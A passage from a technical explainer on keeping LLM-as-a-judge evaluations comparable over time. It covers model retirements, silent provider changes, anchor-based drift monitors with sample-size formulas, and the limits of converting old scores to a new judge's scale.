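The scoring prompt can also disappear. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and evaluation graders to shut down on November 30, 2026, so a team that kept its judge's instructions only on OpenAI's platform needed to copy them before then.

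Retirement dates also depend on who hosts the model. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and support site, standard deployments of GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot ended on Microsoft's cloud on March 31, 2026. OpenAI's own service offers the same snapshot until January 2027. A team could sometimes keep a judge a little longer by changing hosts, but the judge would then run on different software.

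A model's retirement can leave a study incomplete, as happened in Sunkavalli's essay study. Twelve judges were supposed to score Portuguese essays and then English ones, but between the two rounds Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to the project on Amazon's cloud platform. Sunkavalli had planned to send every judge the same 12 essays at several points to check that the model hadn't changed, and all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 now failed. The preregistered plan ruled out a substitute. Sonnet 4 has a complete set of Portuguese scores but no English ones, so the study can compare it with Sonnet 4.5 only in Portuguese.

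Some services replace a retired model without returning an error, which is harder to notice than a refused request. The automation company Make announced in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that it would automatically send requests for several old GPT-4 versions, including the March 2023 snapshot, to GPT-4.1. A team that had chosen that snapshot as its judge on Make would then have been scoring with GPT-4.1, though its workflow might still have displayed the old name.

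### Changes behind a fixed name

Even while a snapshot remains available, the provider can change how it runs. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimizing its inference stack, the software and hardware that run the model, and said the weights were unchanged. Rounding differences after such a change can still alter which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, even at temperature 0. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this change moved any judge's scores. It would probably affect the scores of a few borderline texts much more than a system's average score.

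Bug fixes can have larger effects. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI corrected an error in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The fix shouldn't affect a judge that reads only text, but if a judge checks summaries against charts or scanned pages, its scores from before and after that date may not be comparable, even though the model's name is the same. When OpenAI made a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March, it said no action was necessary, which is reasonable advice for most customers but not for someone who needs an unchanged judge.

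The same model can also answer differently depending on which programming interface a request goes through. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior* reports this for fine-tuned OpenAI models called through two interfaces. The differences recurred every time at temperature 0, so they weren't random. One model changed markedly, while others differed only on specific prompts. The suspected cause is that the two interfaces encode prompts differently, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Models without fine-tuning may be less sensitive, and nobody has measured the effect on summary scores. Still, a team that switches to the newer interface should treat that as a possible change of judge.

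If a team leaves a setting unspecified, its default can change when the team moves to another model version. GPT-5 used medium reasoning effort by default, GPT-5.1 used none, and GPT-5.5 went back to medium. A team that moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 without setting reasoning effort would therefore be comparing scores from a judge that reasons with scores from one that doesn't. GPT-6 Astra removes some settings altogether. It doesn't accept a custom temperature, and it doesn't return the token probabilities needed to calculate G-Eval's exact probability-weighted score.

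### Keeping the weights

A provider can't retire an open-weight model that a team has already downloaded. The team can still run the same judge in five years, whether it is Gemma, Qwen or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, if it keeps the files and has a computer that can run them. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) recommends open models for research where possible, partly because a provider can withdraw a closed model or change its behaviour without users noticing.

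Even with the same weights, some scores can change when the program that runs the judge is updated or moved to a different graphics card. That program adds markers around the prompt, applies default sampling settings and divides the calculation among the processors.

Compression is a more serious change. Storing Gemma 3 27B at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 cuts its memory needs to about a quarter, but it also rounds the parameters. The smaller copy is therefore a different judge, even if a paper calls both "Gemma 3 27B". Having the weights also isn't enough to recover a published score. Herserant and Guigue failed to reproduce G-Eval's fluency results with two open-weight models.

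If a team rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, the host can change the software or stop offering the model, but the team can run the same weights elsewhere. For comparisons over several years, that is a good reason to accept an open-weight judge that is somewhat less accurate than the best hosted model, provided it can still distinguish the systems being compared. For a comparison finished within a month, a dated snapshot is usually good enough.

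### A frozen judge can go out of date

The summaries a judge scores will change even if the judge stays the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well judges assess answers from newer models. The judges were given pairs of answers to Olympiad-style maths problems with known solutions, and had to pick the correct answer in each pair. Both answers came from the same model, and only one was correct. The older or smaller models solved about 25% of the problems, and the newer or larger ones about 45%.

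Singh and colleagues trained three open-weight models as judges, with three training methods each. They measured two differences:

change on newer answers = old judge's accuracy on newer answers − old judge's accuracy on older answers

gain from retraining = retrained judge's accuracy on newer answers − old judge's accuracy on newer answers

Suppose a judge trained on older answers judges 70% of older pairs correctly but only 62% of newer pairs, while a judge trained on newer answers gets 67% of the newer pairs right. The first judge's accuracy is 8 points lower on the newer pairs, and retraining on newer answers raises accuracy on those pairs by 5 points.

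In the actual experiment, the change was negative and the gain was positive for every model and training method. The gain is better evidence that judges go out of date because it compares two judges on the same answers. The change could be negative simply because newer answers are harder for any judge to assess. The gain was very small for judges trained only to imitate correct verdicts and largest for those trained to prefer correct verdicts over wrong ones.

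It is uncertain how much of this applies to a GPT judge that scores summaries. A team normally prompts GPT rather than training it on a particular set of answers, and a summary can't be checked against a single correct answer the way a maths solution can. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also less reliable when scoring summaries from better systems, so a frozen judge may become less useful as those systems improve.

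Retraining or replacing the judge creates a new judge, whose scores are as hard to compare with the old one's as after any other change of judge. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on newer answers were only slightly less accurate on older answers than judges trained on the older ones, and were sometimes more accurate. A team that must use one judge for both old and new systems may therefore be better off with the newer judge.

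### What papers report, and what they should

In 2023, most papers that evaluated GPT models didn't say which version they had used. Balloccu and colleagues examined 212 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. Only 29 of the 70 peer-reviewed papers and 33 of the 142 preprints gave the version or, for experiments on the ChatGPT website, the dates. But about 91% of all 212 papers reported their prompts. The survey covered every kind of task, so version reporting may have been different in papers that used GPT as a judge, and it may have improved since.

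If a paper from that period names only "GPT-4", the model could be either the March or the June 2023 snapshot. Georgiou and colleagues' correlations suggest that the two differ enough to matter.

More recent work has set a higher standard. Sunkavalli stored every request and reply word for word, 110,571 in all, and published them with the scores. The same study mentions a reporting protocol for LLM judges that Usami, Hara and colleagues proposed in 2026. For someone else to reproduce a judge's scores, or at least find out why they differ, a report needs to include:

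- **The model:** the exact snapshot and the model name returned with each reply, or, for downloaded weights, the file version and any compression.
- **The route:** the provider, the programming interface and the dates of every run. For a model on the team's own computers, this means the software version and the type of graphics card.
- **The prompt:** the complete text, including any system message, the rating scale and the order of the criteria.
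- **The settings:** temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and number of runs, including any that were left at their defaults.
- **The scoring code:** how it finds the score in a reply, what it does when there is none, and how it combines several runs.
- **The data:** the source articles, the summaries and the judge's unedited replies.

The judge's unedited replies matter most once the model is no longer available. Nobody can get new scores from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 through OpenAI's standard service, but anyone who has its old replies can still check whether the code extracted the scores correctly and whether the averages are right.

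## How can a changed judge be told apart from a changed system?

A team can have the current judge rescore a fixed set of old texts. Since the texts are the same, a change in their scores larger than noise means the judge has changed. Without this check, a falling average may mean that the summaries got worse or that the judge got stricter, a problem Yang and colleagues call "evaluator-replacement ambiguity".

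Suppose a system's summaries averaged 3.9 for coherence in January and 3.5 in June. The team also has an anchor set of 100 old summaries, which averaged 3.8 in January. Changes to the summarization system can't affect the anchors' scores, because their text is fixed. If the anchors average 3.8 again when June's judge rescores them, the new summaries are probably worse. If they average 3.5, the judge has become 0.3 points stricter on the anchors, and a similar change on the new summaries would explain most of the 0.4-point drop.

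### Li's monitor, step by step

Li turned this check into a continuous monitor. Its main part looks for falling quality in new summaries. A cheap judge scores all of them, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample. The anchor part looks for changes in the stronger judge. At a fixed interval, such as every fifth new summary, the software picks a random anchor for the current judge to score again.

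All scores and human ratings run from 0 to 1. For each criterion, the monitor calculates the gap between the judge's new score and the anchor's human rating:

gap = (judge's score − human rating + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and people agree, and a lower gap means the judge is harsher. Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores every anchor, and the average gap becomes the baseline. A judge that has always been harsher than people has a baseline below 0.5.

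Each new gap produces two factors:

factor for a stricter judge = 1 + stake × (baseline − gap)

factor for a more lenient judge = 1 + stake × (gap − baseline)

Each factor multiplies its own running total, which starts at 1. The monitor sets the stake using only earlier gaps and raises it when those gaps have consistently fallen on one side of the baseline. An upper limit on the stake keeps the factors from becoming negative.

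Here are three invented updates, with a baseline of 0.5 and a stake that stays at 1 for simplicity:

| Anchor | Human | Judge | Gap | Factor, stricter | Total, stricter | Factor, more lenient | Total, more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.984 | 1.125 | 0.984 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.230 | 0.750 | 0.738 |

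For the first anchor, the gap is (0.50 − 0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.375, so the factor for a stricter judge is 1 + (0.5 − 0.375) = 1.125. The second anchor's score moves in the opposite direction, which cancels that increase. After the third anchor, the total for a stricter judge is 1.23, which is almost no evidence of one.

The alarm threshold depends on the number of criteria and the false-alarm rate that the team accepts:

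threshold = 2 × number of criteria / accepted false-alarm rate

With four criteria and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is 2 × 4 / 0.1 = 80. Each running total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1. As long as the judge stays the same, the average gap equals the baseline, so each factor averages 1 and the game is fair. A theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 limits the chance of ever reaching $80 in such a game to 1 in 80. The monitor keeps eight totals (four criteria, two directions each), so the chance that any of them ever reaches 80 is at most 8/80, or 10%. This limit covers the whole game, so a team can check the totals after every anchor and stop whenever it likes.

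The main part of the monitor uses running totals too, but only for drops in quality. It relies on the same strong judge, so a stricter judge can set off its alarm even if the summaries are as good as before. Li therefore combines the two alarms:

- **None:** neither alarm has gone off.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm went off before the main alarm, without it, or at most W summaries after it.
- **System:** the main alarm went off, and the anchor alarm did not follow within W summaries.

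W is the guard window. If the main alarm goes off at summary 600 and the anchor alarm at summary 700, the verdict is "system" with a window of 50 and "judge" with a window of 150. A wider window gives the anchor alarm more time to go off, but the team has to wait longer before it can conclude that the system got worse. A window of 300 lasts hours for a product that produces thousands of summaries a day, but three months for a research group that scores 100 a month.

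### Results on summaries

Li tested the monitor on 60 streams for each condition. Each stream had 1,200 TL;DR summaries, and the change came after the first 300. Li used 200 anchors and collected one anchor score for every five summaries.

Switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash made scores slightly more lenient and set off the anchor alarm in 50 of the 60 streams, after a median delay of 555 summaries, or 111 anchor scores. The other ten streams ended with the verdict "none". Each stream had room for only 180 anchor scores after the change, so longer streams would probably have set off more alarms. None of the 60 received the verdict "system", but this is a weak test of the rule because the main part detects only drops, and a more lenient judge raises scores. Hiding a real decline is the greater danger with a lenient judge.

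The stricter prompt is a better test because it does lower the scores. Li ran 60 streams in which only the prompt changed and 60 in which the summaries also got worse. The verdict was "judge" in 115 of these 120 streams with a guard window of 50, in 119 with a window of 150, and in all 120 with a window of 300. The paper's text gives this last result as 240 of 240, but its table covers 120 streams. On chat answers, where the prompt lowered scores less, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 streams with the widest window.

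In half of those 120 streams, "judge" is only part of the correct answer. When both alarms go off close together, the monitor always returns "judge", because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. A real decline that coincides with a judge update therefore goes unreported until someone rescores the summaries.

The stricter prompt lowered the average overall score by 0.230, which moves the gap by half that, 0.115. If the stake stayed at 1 and the gap were the same for every anchor, the total would pass 80 after 41 anchor scores. Li's median delay was 205 summaries, which is also 41 anchor scores. The exact match is luck, because the real gaps and stake vary.

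When nothing had changed, 2 of the 60 streams produced a false alarm, well within the accepted 10%. Li also applied a z-test, an ordinary significance test, to the same anchor scores, comparing the latest scores with the baseline after every new anchor. This test raised a false alarm in 67% of the unchanged streams because each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm and each stream had 240 comparisons. Only 22 comparisons would be enough to reach 67% if they were independent, but these overlapped heavily.

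The z-test's alarms are weak evidence of a change. It raised an alarm after the change of model in 50 of 60 streams and before the change in the other ten. It also raised one in about 40 streams without a change, so alarms were only about 1.25 times as common after a change. Li's monitor also raised an alarm after the change in 50 streams, but it did so in only 2 streams without a change, a ratio of 25. The z-test does seem faster, with a median delay of 168 summaries for the change of model. Li calls the repeated z-test the industry default without citing a survey, so it is unclear how many teams use it.

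The Page–Hinkley detector, an older method, kept false alarms to 3% after Li calibrated it on 60 additional unchanged streams. It detected the stricter prompt every time, but detected the change of model in only 40% of streams.

All these streams are simulations that reuse stored scores, so an anchor drawn twice gets the same score each time from the same judge. A live judge would add run-to-run noise, which slows detection. Noise also makes the baseline inexact, so the game is no longer quite fair, and over a very long period even an unchanged judge could set off the alarm. Scoring every anchor several times before monitoring starts would reduce the baseline error.

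### Too few anchors, or too seldom

If the judge rescores anchors too rarely, the main alarm goes off long before the anchor alarm, and the verdict is wrong. With 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 summaries, an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores led to the verdict "system" in 58 of 60 streams, although the summarizer had not changed.

In another test, Li kept 200 anchors and the stricter prompt and varied only how often the judge scored an anchor. These results are for 30 streams per setting and a guard window of 50:

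| One anchor score per | Median delay of anchor alarm | Anchor scores in that time | Wrong verdict "system" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 summaries | 202 summaries | 40 | at most 5% |
| 10 summaries | 330 summaries | 33 | 42% |
| 20 summaries | 640 summaries | 32 | 90% |

The alarm took 30 to 40 anchor scores to go off at every setting, so scoring anchors half as often nearly doubles the delay. A team that pays for more strong-judge scores on new summaries also needs to score anchors more often, because its main alarm will go off sooner.

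A milder change takes more anchor scores to detect. The change of model had been detected in 50 of 60 streams, but this fell to 23 with 150 anchors and one anchor score per eight summaries, and to 4 with 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 summaries. In the last case, the judge scored only 45 anchors between the change and the end of the stream. This time the failure would not have led anyone to blame the system, because the verdict was "none".

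The size of the anchor set matters because a small set can happen to contain few of the texts that the new judge scores differently. A larger set doesn't supply evidence any faster, since the monitor scores one anchor at a time. Li's comparison of 50 and 200 anchors also changed the frequency, so it doesn't show how much size alone contributes.

Scoring anchors often is affordable. Li estimates $0.00156 per strong-judge score, so the 240 anchor scores in a stream cost about 37 cents, though the human ratings probably cost far more.

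### A cheaper check with 20 texts

A team that knows the date of a possible change, such as an announced update, doesn't need continuous monitoring and can use a simpler check, which Sunkavalli tested on the Portuguese practice essays. Both versions of the judge score each essay three times, and each version's scores for an essay are averaged. A paired t-test then measures whether the average difference between the two versions, essay by essay, is larger than chance would produce.

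Suppose 20 essays score 45 points lower on average with the new version, and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 70. The standard error of the average is 70 / √20 = 15.7 points. The average difference is 2.9 standard errors from zero, more than the roughly 2.1 that the test requires for 20 essays, so the judge has changed.

For four of the five updates that Sunkavalli studied, this check with 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting the change. Twenty essays were too few to reliably detect the fifth update, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, which lowered scores by only 19 points out of 1,000. With about 100 essays, the chance of detecting it was 99%. When both sets of scores came from the same version, the check raised a false alarm in 4% to 6% of tests.

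The check doesn't require human ratings, and it doesn't require the old model if the team saved its scores. Human ratings also matter less in Li's monitor than they seem to. Each anchor's rating is the same before and after the change, so it cancels out when the monitor compares the average gap with the baseline. In practice, the ratings help reduce noise. The judge's raw scores vary with the random mix of good and bad summaries drawn, and subtracting the ratings removes part of that variation. Subtracting the old judge's scores for the same texts usually removes more.

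Sunkavalli also tried to detect updates by tracking the judge's agreement with the human scores. At a similar false-alarm rate, 20 essays gave a 77% chance of detecting the largest Sonnet update, which lowered scores by 133 points. A fall in agreement also doesn't show whether the judge became stricter or more lenient, which the team needs to know to convert its old scores.

A weekly t-test has the same flaw as the repeated z-test. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. A team that tests weekly could lower the significance level to 0.05 / 52 (about 0.001) or use a method like Li's.

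### How many texts to score twice

The number of texts depends on the smallest shift that the team wants to detect and on how much the individual differences vary:

number of texts = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / smallest shift)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* uses the same multiple to state how small an effect its own tests could have found. For a judge that scores from 1 to 5, the formula gives these numbers of texts:

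| Smallest shift | Differences with SD 0.5 | Differences with SD 0.8 | Differences with SD 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8 | 21 | 38 |
| 0.2 points | 49 | 126 | 238 |
| 0.1 points | 196 | 502 | 949 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many texts. For very small samples, the team should add two or three texts, because the formula ignores the uncertainty in the standard deviation.

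Li's change of model, a realistic case, raised the average overall score by 0.048 on the 0-to-1 scale and changed about 30% of the scores. If each of those scores moved by one step, the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the formula gives about 57 summaries. For coverage, where the average rose by 0.071, it gives about 26. If some scores moved by more than one step, more summaries would be needed.

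A team can find its own standard deviation by scoring 20 or 30 texts with both judges first. Part of it is run-to-run noise, which repeated runs reduce:

variance of the differences = variance of the real changes + 2 × run variance / number of runs

With a run variance of 0.3, a variance of 0.04 for the real changes and one run per judge, the total variance is 0.64, which is a standard deviation of 0.8. Detecting a shift of 0.2 points then takes 126 texts. With three runs per judge, the total variance falls to 0.24 and 48 texts are enough, but each judge has to produce 144 scores instead of 126. If suitable texts are easy to find, using more texts and scoring each one once therefore takes fewer scores.

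### Changes that leave the average alone

Li's monitor and the t-test both use only average scores, so they can miss a reordering or a loss of resolution. Zhang and Yang therefore propose three checks on the anchors. The first finds a loss of resolution if more than half of the anchors have the same score, or if the gap between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations. The next compares the rankings from the old and new judges. If the two judges agree less with each other than either does with itself on a rerun, the update has reordered the texts. Finally, if the order is intact but more than 10% of the pass/fail decisions have changed, the scores have mainly shifted up or down.

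About 24 anchors are enough for this diagnosis if the judge still works properly. With samples of 16 to 24 anchors, Zhang and Yang reached the same verdict on Qwen and Gemma as with all 48 at least 94% of the time. For Mistral 3.2, the gap between clean and flawed proposals was unreliable with fewer than 40 anchors, because the gap is divided by the spread of the scores, which had almost disappeared. When they also checked how many proposals shared the most common score, 12 anchors gave the right verdict 84% of the time and 32 gave it every time.

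The anchor set must include known good and known bad texts. When Zhang and Yang picked eight anchors at random, they couldn't calculate the gap in 62% of draws. A set of 24 anchors can also miss small shifts, because by the formula above it reliably detects only shifts of at least 0.57 standard deviations of the differences.

The limits of 0.30 and 10% are conventions that Zhang and Yang formalized after seeing some of the data. The same limits later gave sensible diagnoses for the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. But for GPT-5.5, 12.5% of the anchor decisions changed, which was so close to the 10% limit that smaller samples gave the same diagnosis as the full set only about 70% of the time.

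### Testing the model without scoring anything

Other methods look for changes in the model itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers requested the probabilities of a single token every hour from 189 model services run by 10 providers. In more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. They had no confirmed list of real changes to check these against. They asked two of the providers, and both declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

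Many services don't return token probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model alters how often each token appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that needs only the model's replies. Its prompts have to be found separately for each service, whereas *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set for all services and, like Li, accumulates evidence in a way that allows constant checking.

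These tests are useful as an early warning, but they can't replace anchors. They may flag a software update that changes token probabilities slightly without noticeably moving any summary's score. They would also miss an edit to the scoring prompt or a bug in the code that reads the scores, which an anchor set can reveal.

### Anchors that no longer match the texts

Anchors measure how the judge's scores changed on the anchor texts, but the change on current texts can be larger, as Zhang and Yang found for GPT-5.5, or smaller, as they found for Gemma 4. A change that affects only one kind of text is even easier to miss. If a new judge scores summaries of legal documents 0.2 lower and a tenth of the anchors are such summaries, the average anchor score falls by only 0.02.

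Borrowing an anchor set from another project is risky for the same reason. Sunkavalli compared each judge's severity on the Portuguese and English essays, and the difference ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. Even on the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed severity by almost as much. Anchors should therefore come from the team's own summaries and be scored with its own prompt.

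An unchanged judge can also come to agree less with people as the texts it scores change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this "judge drift" in *PromptOps*. Suppose a new system writes longer summaries that people like just as much, but the judge has always marked long summaries down. The average score falls, the anchor scores stay the same, and Li's monitor returns "system". The system has changed, but only new human ratings can reveal that its summaries are no worse.

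Netflix collects such ratings for the short texts that explain why it recommends a title. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a weekly sample of about 300 explanations, each rated by at least three people. The majority rating is the reference. An alert goes off if the judge matches it less well than this limit:

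limit = average rater's agreement − 2 × standard deviation between raters

If three raters have agreement rates of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, their average is 0.86 and their standard deviation is 0.04, so the judge needs at least 0.78, which is two standard deviations below the average. In a week with difficult texts, the raters tend to disagree more and the limit falls. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judge, since each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

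The judge never fell below the limit during the five-week trial, so the trial doesn't show how well the alert would detect a real problem. Fresh ratings alone can't separate a changed judge from harder texts, because both lower the agreement, but a team that also rescores its anchors can tell the two apart. The method requires 900 or more human ratings a week, though a smaller team could collect a few dozen after each major change to its system.

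Human ratings can also go out of date. At Netflix, the weekly reviews turned up explanations that met every criterion but were still confusing, and when such a pattern recurred, the experts revised the rating guidelines. Ratings from before a revision reflect an older idea of quality. An alarm based on them still seems to indicate a changed judge, because an unchanged judge keeps the same average gap to the same old ratings. Li is more cautious and warns that outdated ratings make it harder to interpret an alarm this way. But the alarm can no longer show whether the judge got worse, since a new judge that follows the current guidelines better would also depart from the baseline.

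Replacing or rerating the anchors solves this but resets the baseline. To avoid a gap in monitoring, the team can score the old and new anchors with the same judge before retiring the old ones.

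## Can old scores be converted to the new judge's scale?

A formula can often convert a system's old average to the new judge's scale, but it can't reliably convert the score of a single text. If the new judge ranks texts differently, no formula can remove all the disagreement. Scoring the old texts again with the new judge avoids the problem and is often affordable.

### From a constant to a curve

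To fit a conversion formula, a team needs texts that both judges have scored. The simplest formula adds a constant, the average difference between the two sets of scores. A straight line also allows for a new judge that spreads its scores more widely or more narrowly. Isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never falls, so the conversion never reverses the order of two scores. The table shows all three for five invented summaries.

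| Summary | Old judge | New judge | Constant | Line | Isotonic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.18 | 4.30 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.54 | 3.25 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.90 | 3.25 |
| D | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.26 | 2.20 |
| E | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Average error | | | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The constant is −0.6, and the line is 1.28 × old score − 1.58. All three formulas produce the right average, but none scores C above B, as the new judge does. Isotonic regression starts with the new scores, arranged from the lowest old score to the highest: 1.5, 2.2, 3.5, 3.0, 4.3. Where they fall from 3.5 to 3.0, it replaces both scores with their average, 3.25. It can therefore tie B and C, but it can't reverse their order.

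A formula that can convert a higher old score to a lower new one could turn 4.0 into 3.0 and leave 3.5 unchanged, which would put B and C in the right order. But suppose a sixth summary also scored 4.0 with the old judge and gets 3.8 from the new one. The formula would have to turn 4.0 into both 3.0 and 3.8. The best single value is 3.4, which is off by 0.4 for both summaries. The two summaries differ in some way that affects only the new judge's score, such as a factual error that the old judge missed, and the old score contains no information about that difference.

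The curve's error of 0.10 in the table is also an underestimate, because it was measured on the same five summaries used to fit the curve, and a fair test would use other texts.

### Tests on research proposals

Such a test appears in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. Zhang and Yang fitted several formulas on 40 anchor proposals and used them to predict the new judge's scores for the other proposals. One of the formulas matches percentiles, so that an old score higher than 70% of the old scores becomes the new score that is higher than 70% of the new ones. The average errors, in points, were:

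| Formula | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old score unchanged) | 0.833 | 1.011 | 0.631 |
| Constant | 0.872 | 1.195 | 0.796 |
| Line | 0.811 | 1.203 | 0.164 |
| Isotonic curve | 0.853 | 1.367 | 0.095 |
| Matching percentiles | 0.872 | 1.329 | 0.062 |

For Qwen, the line reduced the error by only 0.02 points. For Gemma, every formula gave larger errors than leaving the old scores unchanged, and the more flexible formulas gave the largest. Mistral's small errors don't show that conversion works, because a formula that always predicts Mistral 3.2's most common score is nearly always right.

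An earlier, preregistered test used a line fitted on 24 anchor proposals to convert old scores to the new version's scale. To pass, the line had to remove at least two thirds of the average difference between versions on other proposals. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma. For Gemma, the line increased the average difference from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations (SD). Gemma 3's anchor scores were too close together to show what the slope should be, and the fitted line, 2.5 × old score − 11.67, turns an old 5 into 0.83.

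The formulas did better when Zhang and Yang fitted them on random proposals from the wider pool. With 80 of these, the line typically removed 81% of Qwen's average difference. It removed only 25% of Gemma's, but that difference started at just 0.11 SD. An estimate from 80 proposals has a standard error of about 0.12 SD, so no formula fitted on so few could be expected to correct such a small shift.

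Even a line fitted to the whole pool hardly improved the agreement between single scores. The standard deviation of the differences between versions fell from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma, less than 8% in both cases. Much of Qwen's spread was run-to-run noise, but for Gemma the line did not capture real differences between proposals.

A constant can't correct for Gemma's shift, because the shift had opposite signs for weak and strong proposals. Subtracting the average shift of 0.11 SD from every old score would increase the error from 0.43 to 0.54 SD for the strongest third of proposals, and would only reduce it from 0.80 to 0.69 SD for the weakest third.

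The update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shifted scores more uniformly, and conversion was more useful there. An isotonic curve fitted on the anchors reduced pass/fail disagreements between the two versions from 33% of the proposals to 19%, though Zhang and Yang made this comparison after seeing their planned results. Their planned measure, how well the converted scores picked out GPT-5.5's top 30%, didn't change, because a curve that never falls can't change a ranking. Conversion can therefore help a team that applies a pass mark, but not one that picks the best texts by their old scores.

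### Why averages convert better than single scores

Sunkavalli had more success with a constant correction based on human scores instead of another judge's. The method finds the average difference between a judge's scores and human scores on 100 practice essays, then subtracts it from all the judge's later scores. Without this correction, a school that moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen a false decline of 133 points. Correcting each version separately reduced the average decline to 0.1 points. The result depends on which 100 essays a school uses, but for about 95% of schools the remaining change would be within 13 points of zero.

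Conversion worked less well for single essays. On essays not used for calibration, adding a constant reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160, and fitting a line reduced it to 154. Matching percentiles reduced it only to 178, probably because the formula fit chance features of the 100 calibration essays. Calibrating the constant on more essays would not have helped much, since ten already reduced the error to 167.

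Many pass/fail decisions also remained wrong after the correction. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1% before the correction. Afterward, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, for a total of 26%.

A judge's error has two parts, and a constant removes only one of them:

typical error² = average error² + spread of errors²

Sonnet 4.6's error of 243 points against the human scores combines an average offset of 189 with variation between essays of 153 (243² = 189² + 153²). Adjusting every score by a constant removes only the offset. For Sonnet 4.5, this removes 56 points and leaves an error of about 161. The two versions then agree on average, but each still differs from the human score of a typical essay by more than 150 points, partly because the human scores also contain error.

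The two studies are therefore compatible. Sunkavalli succeeded on an average, in which the errors on single essays largely cancel out, while Zhang and Yang failed on single proposals. The studies mostly agree where they measured the same thing. Random texts were enough to correct most of Qwen's average shift, and Sunkavalli's calibrated judges remained inaccurate on single essays.

A conversion formula should also be based on texts that resemble the ones it will convert. Sunkavalli drew the calibration essays at random from the same collection as the test essays. Zhang and Yang's anchor set instead deliberately includes clean and flawed proposals, extremes that help to show whether a judge still works.

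### A test before choosing a remedy

Zhang and Yang propose a compatibility test that takes about 200 judge calls, roughly enough to score 48 anchors twice with each version (192 calls). A team asks three questions in a fixed order and takes the action prescribed for the first problem it finds.

| Question | Sign of a problem | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell good texts from bad? | More than half of the anchors get the same score, or the gap between clean and flawed ones is below 0.30 SD | Don't use the new judge |
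| Has the order of the texts changed? | The two judges' rankings agree less than two runs of either judge do | Rescore the texts or keep the old judge |
| Have scores mainly moved up or down? | More than 10% of pass/fail decisions change | Convert the old scores with a formula fitted on the anchors |

The order of the checks matters because a judge that gives almost everything the same score can do well on the later ones. Mistral 3.2's top 30% barely changed between runs, and the conversion formulas predicted its scores almost perfectly.

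With the thresholds fixed in advance, both the GPT pair and the DeepSeek pair qualified for conversion under the test. But these trials used only the thresholds for the first and last questions. On the anchors, the rankings from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between runs of the same version. Taken literally, the middle question would have required rescoring, because it rules out conversion if the ranking changes at all. A team could add a margin, for example by ignoring drops in the correlation smaller than 0.05, but nobody has tested what margin works best.

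Zhang and Yang state other limits. A result close to a threshold needs checking on a larger sample, which they did for the GPT pair but not for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek trial therefore tests only the diagnosis, not whether conversion would have helped. The result applies only to the kind of text in the anchor set, and they haven't tried the procedure in practice on a switch to a different model family.

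Switching to a judge from a different family is likely to be harder to correct for than an update within a family. The researchers compared their six open-weight judges across families and found Kendall correlations between rankings of 0.18 to 0.56, with a median of 0.30. Between 40% and 77% of the top 30% changed. Replacing Qwen 3.6 with Gemma 4 moved the average score by 0.82 SD, more than any of the three updates within a family.

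### Scoring some or all of the texts again

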